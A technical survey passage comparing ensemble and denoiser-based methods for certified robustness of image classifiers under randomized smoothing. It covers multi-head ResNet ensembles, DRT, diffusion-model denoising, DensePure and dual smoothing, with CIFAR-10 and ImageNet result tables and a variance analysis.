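*On Multi-Head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) reduces the computation an ensemble needs by letting its members share layers. The network is a ResNet110 with one copy of its first two blocks of layers and five copies of the third block and the output layer. Each of the five copies is a head and acts as one member. The network averages the heads' scores, and CERTIFY runs on the result as usual.

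Every noisy copy passes through the shared layers only once. On one graphics card, certifying an image took 17.3 seconds with a single network, 91.3 seconds with five separate networks and 30.3 seconds with five heads. Certification with five heads therefore takes 1.75 times as long as with a single network, while five separate networks take more than five times as long. The saving in memory is smaller. The third block holds about three quarters of a single network's parameters, so the five-head network has roughly four times as many parameters as a single network.

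Members that share layers could end up almost identical. To prevent this, Fang and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the heads' parameters towards being orthogonal. They also use a scheme they call circular teaching, in which the loss of one head determines how much each training image counts for the next. Images on which the first head has a high loss, averaged over two noisy copies, count for less. (Another rule is supposed to give different weights to the heads, but with the published settings it gives all five a weight of 0.2.)

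The table separates the effect of the heads from the effect of circular teaching. SmoothMix, a 2021 training method, mixes adversarial examples with clean images. All figures are ACRs on CIFAR-10.

| Training, noise level | One network | Five separate networks | Five heads | Five heads, circular teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.537 |
| Gaussian, 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.634 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
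| Gaussian, 1.0 | 0.532 | 0.601 | 0.590 | 0.656 |
| Consistency, 0.25 | 0.546 | 0.577 | 0.573 | 0.580 |
| Consistency, 0.5 | 0.708 | 0.741 | 0.744 | 0.745 |
| Consistency, 1.0 | 0.778 | 0.809 | 0.774 | 0.830 |
| SmoothMix, 0.25 | 0.545 | 0.585 | 0.588 | 0.589 |
| SmoothMix, 0.5 | 0.728 | 0.755 | 0.750 | 0.759 |
| SmoothMix, 1.0 | 0.826 | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.870 |

With Gaussian training, the heads alone achieved between 73% and 95% of the gain from five separate networks. This makes sense if separately trained networks already have a correlation of about 0.82 under noise, because sharing layers then cannot make them much more alike. The only failure was consistency training at noise level 1.0, where the heads alone did slightly worse than a single network.

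Circular teaching raised ACR in every row, but not always for the same reason. With SmoothMix at noise level 0.5, the full method raised certified accuracy at radius 1.75 from the single network's 20.6% to 25.6%, but lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 61.4% to 53.4%. Giving hard images less influence would be expected to have this effect, and Sun and colleagues criticize ACR gains of this kind. With Gaussian training at noise levels 0.5 and 1.0, the full method beat five separate networks at every listed radius, including 0, so the gain there did not come at the expense of hard images.

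### Different seeds or joint training

Fang and colleagues also applied circular teaching to five complete ResNet110s, which allows a direct test of whether different seeds are enough. With Gaussian training, the five jointly trained networks had ACRs of 0.535, 0.673 and 0.675 at noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, compared with 0.530, 0.634 and 0.601 for five networks that differed only in their seed.

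At the two higher noise levels, joint training added 0.039 and 0.074 to the ACR. By the 1 − 1/k rule, adding unlimited seeds to those five networks would gain only about 0.025 and 0.017. An ensemble of this architecture can therefore achieve more than extra seeds alone would provide. The additional gain may not come from diversity, since joint training may simply produce better individual networks. Checking this would require the ACR of each jointly trained network on its own.

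Joint training can be slow, and the two groups disagree about how much training time DRT adds. Yang and colleagues call the extra time negligible. Fang and colleagues report that DRT starts from fully trained networks and continues for another 150 epochs (passes through the training data). On their graphics card, one DRT epoch for three Gaussian-trained members took 1,055 seconds, about 16 times as long as an ordinary epoch for all three, and needed 21 gigabytes of graphics memory.

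The next table uses their timings to compare the approaches. The training hours assume 150 epochs, plus another 150 for DRT. The ACRs for DRT are the best that Yang and colleagues reported. All ensembles were evaluated on a tenth of the test images.

| Noise level | Ensemble | ACR | Training, hours | Certifying one image, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Ten seeds, consistency | 0.575 | 18 | 78.5 |
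| 0.25 | Three with DRT, Gaussian | 0.551 | 47 | 24.4 |
| 0.25 | Five heads, SmoothMix | 0.577 | 19 | 12.3 |
| 0.5 | Ten seeds, consistency | 0.754 | 18 | 78.5 |
| 0.5 | Three with DRT, SmoothAdv | 0.760 | 94 | 24.3 |
| 0.5 | Five heads, SmoothMix | 0.753 | 19 | 12.2 |
| 1.0 | Ten seeds, SmoothAdv | 0.815 | 105 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | Three with DRT, SmoothAdv | 0.868 | 93 | 24.5 |
| 1.0 | Five heads, SmoothMix | 0.818 | 19 | 12.4 |

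At the two lower noise levels, the five-head network nearly matches ten separate networks and certifies images more than six times as fast. DRT's extra training helps little at these levels. DRT looks much better at noise level 1.0, where it has a higher ACR than ten SmoothAdv networks with slightly less training and a third of the certification time.

The ACRs in this table also depend on the choice of test images. At noise level 1.0, the same kind of five-head SmoothMix network had an ACR of 0.870 on the usual 500 images, compared with 0.818 in this table, and the ten SmoothAdv networks had 0.855, compared with 0.815. Both shifts are larger than most of the differences between ways of building an ensemble, so results from different papers are comparable only when the test images are the same.

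## Averaging over denoisers and over repeated denoising

Nearly all the networks in the experiments above learned to classify noisy images during training. Denoised smoothing uses an ordinary classifier instead and puts a denoiser in front of it, a second network that removes the noise from each noisy copy. The two together are the base classifier:

F(x + ε) = C(D(x + ε)),

where D is the denoiser and C gives the classifier's top class. As with ensembles, Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers the pair and CERTIFY runs unchanged. Salman and colleagues introduced the method in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) to certify existing classifiers without retraining them, including classifiers available only through an online service. Their certified accuracy came close to that of Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained networks when they could use the classifier's internals to train the denoiser. When they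 could not, a clear gap remained.

An ensemble of such pairs can vary the classifier, the denoiser or, if the denoiser is random, only the random numbers it uses.

### Four denoisers and one classifier

Horváth and colleagues avoided training several classifiers by combining four denoisers with one ResNet110 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, taking all five networks from Salman and colleagues. The denoisers share an architecture but differ in their learning schedules. Each denoiser cleans the same noisy copy, the ResNet110 scores the four cleaned images, and soft voting turns the scores into one vote. The table shows the results at noise level 0.25, with certified accuracies in percent. The last row repeats the earlier result for one ResNet110 with Gaussian training.

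| Base classifier | ACR | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best denoiser with ResNet110 | 0.378 | 76.4 | 56.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| Four denoisers with ResNet110 | 0.445 | 75.2 | 62.2 | 45.8 | 29.0 |
| Noise-trained ResNet110 | 0.450 | 77.6 | 60.0 | 45.6 | 30.6 |

ACR rose by about 18%. The ensemble certified 49 more of the 500 images at radius 0.75. At radius 0 it classified six fewer correctly, a difference small enough to be chance. Four separately trained Gaussian ResNet110s would gain about 17% at this noise level by the 1 − 1/k rule, so sharing one classifier does not seem to have made the members too similar. But this is only one comparison, and the denoisers may differ in quality as well as in how they respond to noise.

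The ensemble only matches a single noise-trained ResNet110, and it needs four denoiser runs and four classifier runs per noisy copy. It is useful mainly to someone who cannot retrain the classifier.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

Horváth and colleagues remarked that strong denoisers were hard to train. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided the problem by using diffusion models that others had already trained to generate images. During training, a diffusion model receives a mixture of an image x and Gaussian noise,

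√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

and learns to recover x. The time step t sets α_t, which falls as the noise grows. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so Carlini and colleagues look for the time step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ² and multiply the noisy copy by √α_t before denoising it. Here σ is the noise level on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, which runs from −1 to 1 and is therefore twice σ_ε. For σ_ε = 0.25, σ is 0.5, α_t is 0.8 and the multiplier is about 0.89.

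A diffusion model generates an image in many small steps, each of which removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the number of steps needed to denoise an image this way grows with t. Carlini and colleagues instead run the model once and use its immediate estimate of the clean image. They found that classifiers were more accurate on these one-shot estimates than on images denoised in many steps. Their explanation is that the noisy copy already holds all the available information about x, and further steps can only destroy some of it.

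The CIFAR-10 system combined a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a vision transformer with 87 million. The ImageNet system combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT, a transformer with 305 million. Both classifiers had been pretrained on a larger set of images, an advantage the ResNets lacked.

On ImageNet at radius 0.5, this base classifier certified 71.1% of images, against 57.0% for Horváth and colleagues' best ensemble of three ResNet50s. At radius 3.0, however, the ensemble certified more, 21.2% against 13.1%. Carlini and colleagues claim an advantage over every earlier certified defence up to radius 2 on ImageNet, but their table shows Yang and colleagues' DRT ensembles slightly ahead at radius 1.5 (39.8% against 38.1%) and 2.0 (30.4% against 29.5%).

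### Voting over repeated denoising

A one-shot estimate involves no random numbers, so repeating it on the same noisy copy returns the same image. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) made the denoiser random again by running it in ten steps, so each run produces a different plausible clean image.

1. Run the ten-step denoiser 40 times with different random seeds.
2. Classify each of the 40 cleaned images.
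3. Return the most common label as the base classifier's single vote.

The certificate remains valid because Cohen and colleagues' theorem also allows a random base classifier, as long as each noisy copy gets fresh random numbers. The 40 labels for a noisy copy depend on the same noise draw, so they must count as one vote. As with ensembles, the extra runs do not raise the largest certifiable radius.

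Xiao and colleagues prove that an ideal diffusion model, started from a noisy image z, returns a clean image x with a probability density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²),

where p(x) is the density of natural images. Likely outputs are thus both realistic and close to z, and the vote approximates the most probable label among them. A one-shot estimate approximates the mean of this distribution, according to the analysis in *DiffSmooth* (2023). The mean of several sharp images can be a blurred one, unlike anything in the classifier's training data. DensePure's classifier sees the separate images, and the averaging happens afterwards, among the labels.

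Xiao and colleagues compared DensePure with one-shot denoising, using the same diffusion models and classifiers and 500 test images per dataset. On CIFAR-10 at noise level 0.25, DensePure raised certified accuracy from 56.2% to 64.6% at radius 0.5 and from 41.6% to 50.4% at radius 0.75, but lowered it from 88.0% to 87.6% at radius 0. On ImageNet at noise level 1.0, DensePure raised certified accuracy from 64.6% to 67.8% at radius 0 and from 31.0% to 42.2% at radius 2.0.

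The gains were larger with a weaker classifier. On CIFAR-10 at noise level 0.25, certified accuracy rose by 11 points at radius 0.25 and 13 points at radius 0.75 with a convolutional network, compared with 2.8 and 8.8 points with the transformer.

Certified accuracy increased with the number of runs per noisy copy and had almost levelled off at 40, though Xiao and colleagues show the intermediate results only as plots. More denoising steps lowered certified accuracy with a single run, as Carlini and colleagues also found, but raised it with a vote. Xiao and colleagues suspect that extra steps improve image quality but also add randomness, which the vote removes.

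For each noisy copy, DensePure's forty runs of ten steps take 400 denoiser evaluations and 40 classifier evaluations, where the one-shot method needs one of each. With 100,000 noisy copies, that is 40 million denoiser evaluations for one CIFAR-10 image. Carlini and colleagues' denoiser and classifier process 825 noisy copies per second on a data-centre graphics card, or about two minutes per image. At that rate, DensePure could take up to 13 hours per image. Xiao and colleagues give no timings, but they list the amount of computation as a limitation. They also tested ten runs of two steps, which takes a twentieth of the denoiser evaluations. On ImageNet with two convolutional classifiers, this smaller setting still beat one-shot denoising at all three noise levels.

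### What repetition can average out

The variance model needs one more split to describe a random denoiser. For a fixed trained pair, the margin varies partly because the input noise differs between copies and partly because the denoiser's random numbers differ between runs on the same copy. Call these two variances V_in and V_d. Averaging the scores of K runs on one copy leaves

V_in + V_d/K.

More runs cannot bring the total below the first term, because all K runs start from the same noisy image. If the noise has made a cat look more like a dog, more runs only make the answer "dog" more certain. DensePure counts labels instead of averaging scores, so the formula is only approximate for it, but the same limit applies.

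Suppose that on 80% of noisy copies a single run gives the correct label 70% of the time, and on the other 20% it does so only 20% of the time. With one run per copy, p_A is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 and the radius is 0.25σ_ε. With many runs per copy, the majority vote is correct on every copy in the first group but none in the second, so p_A rises to 0.80 and the radius to 0.84σ_ε. More runs can't raise p_A further, because most runs on the remaining 20% of copies give the wrong label.

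Separately trained models can lower the floor, because they may respond differently to the same input noise. With M such models and K runs of each, the variance is

V_in · (ζ_p + (1 − ζ_p)/M) + V_d/(MK),

where ζ_p is here the correlation between two models' margins after averaging out each model's own randomness. Take V_in = 0.6, V_d = 0.4 and ζ_p = 0.8 as an illustration. Forty runs of one model leave a variance of 0.61, and so do four models with one run each. Four models with ten runs each leave 0.52, for the same number of runs as the forty.

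These formulas compare several random runs with one random run. A one-shot denoiser has V_d = 0, so DensePure's vote partly removes variation that its own sampling introduced. Its advantage over one-shot denoising must have another source, probably the sharper images it gives the classifier. That advantage therefore doesn't measure how much an ensemble of trained models would gain.

### Results up to late 2025

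The table lists certified accuracies in percent. Each figure is the highest across noise levels at that radius, except for dual smoothing, which chooses a noise level for each image.

| Base classifier and source | CIFAR-10, r = 0.5 | 0.75 | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet ensembles, Horváth and colleagues | 60.4 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 |
| One-shot diffusion, Carlini and colleagues | 63.0 | 45.3 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
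| One-shot diffusion, rerun by Xiao and colleagues | 56.2 | 41.6 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| DensePure, Xiao and colleagues | 64.6 | 50.4 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 |
| One-shot diffusion, rerun by Sun and colleagues | 57.0 | 38.2 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned, Sun and colleagues | 45.3 | 34.2 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The three one-shot rows use the same models, but their results at radius 1.5 on ImageNet range from 34.8% to 47.0%. All three groups used 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image. The choice of test images is unlikely to explain the whole range, so comparisons within one paper are much safer than comparisons between papers.

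DensePure's gain on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on which baseline result is used. At radius 0.5, the gain is 8.4 points over Xiao and colleagues' rerun of the baseline but only 1.6 over the figure Carlini and colleagues published. Carlini and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer, which raised their figures to 65.5% at radius 0.5 and 48.7% at 0.75. These are close to DensePure's figures, and their method uses one denoiser evaluation per noisy copy instead of 400. Xiao and colleagues did not try a fine-tuned classifier, so combining fine-tuning with DensePure might give a larger gain.

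Dual smoothing uses the same pairs of diffusion model and transformer as Carlini and colleagues, and selects the noise level with a ResNet110 for CIFAR-10 or a ResNet50 for ImageNet. On ImageNet, the best fixed noise level outperforms dual smoothing at every listed radius, even though only the dual system has a fine-tuned classifier. But a fixed noise level of 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 2.0, and a level of 1.0 lowers accuracy at radius 0 from 74.4% to 56.0%. The advantage of dual smoothing is that one system covers the whole range, with 74.0% at radius 0 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, it certifies 48.0% of images at radius 1.0, against 41.0% for an earlier method that also varies the noise level.

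On CIFAR-10, the ResNet ensembles from 2021 remain competitive at larger radii. Ten SmoothAdv-trained ResNet110s certify 52.4% of images at radius 0.75 and 38.8% at radius 1.0, compared with 50.4% and 37.4% for DensePure. Sun and colleagues also use a model trained for smoothing as their expert for large radii. Their system can choose between two such experts for each image, but it does not average them.

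Every diffusion result in the table uses a single diffusion model and a single classifier, so none of them measures the gain from averaging separately trained pairs. The gains from ResNet ensembles may not carry over to classifiers that share a denoiser. These classifiers would all receive the same cleaned image, with the same details removed or added, so their errors might be more alike than those of separate ResNets. Sharing a denoiser would also save compute, since each noisy copy would need denoising only once. Two transformers fine-tuned from different seeds behind one diffusion model would be enough for a first estimate.
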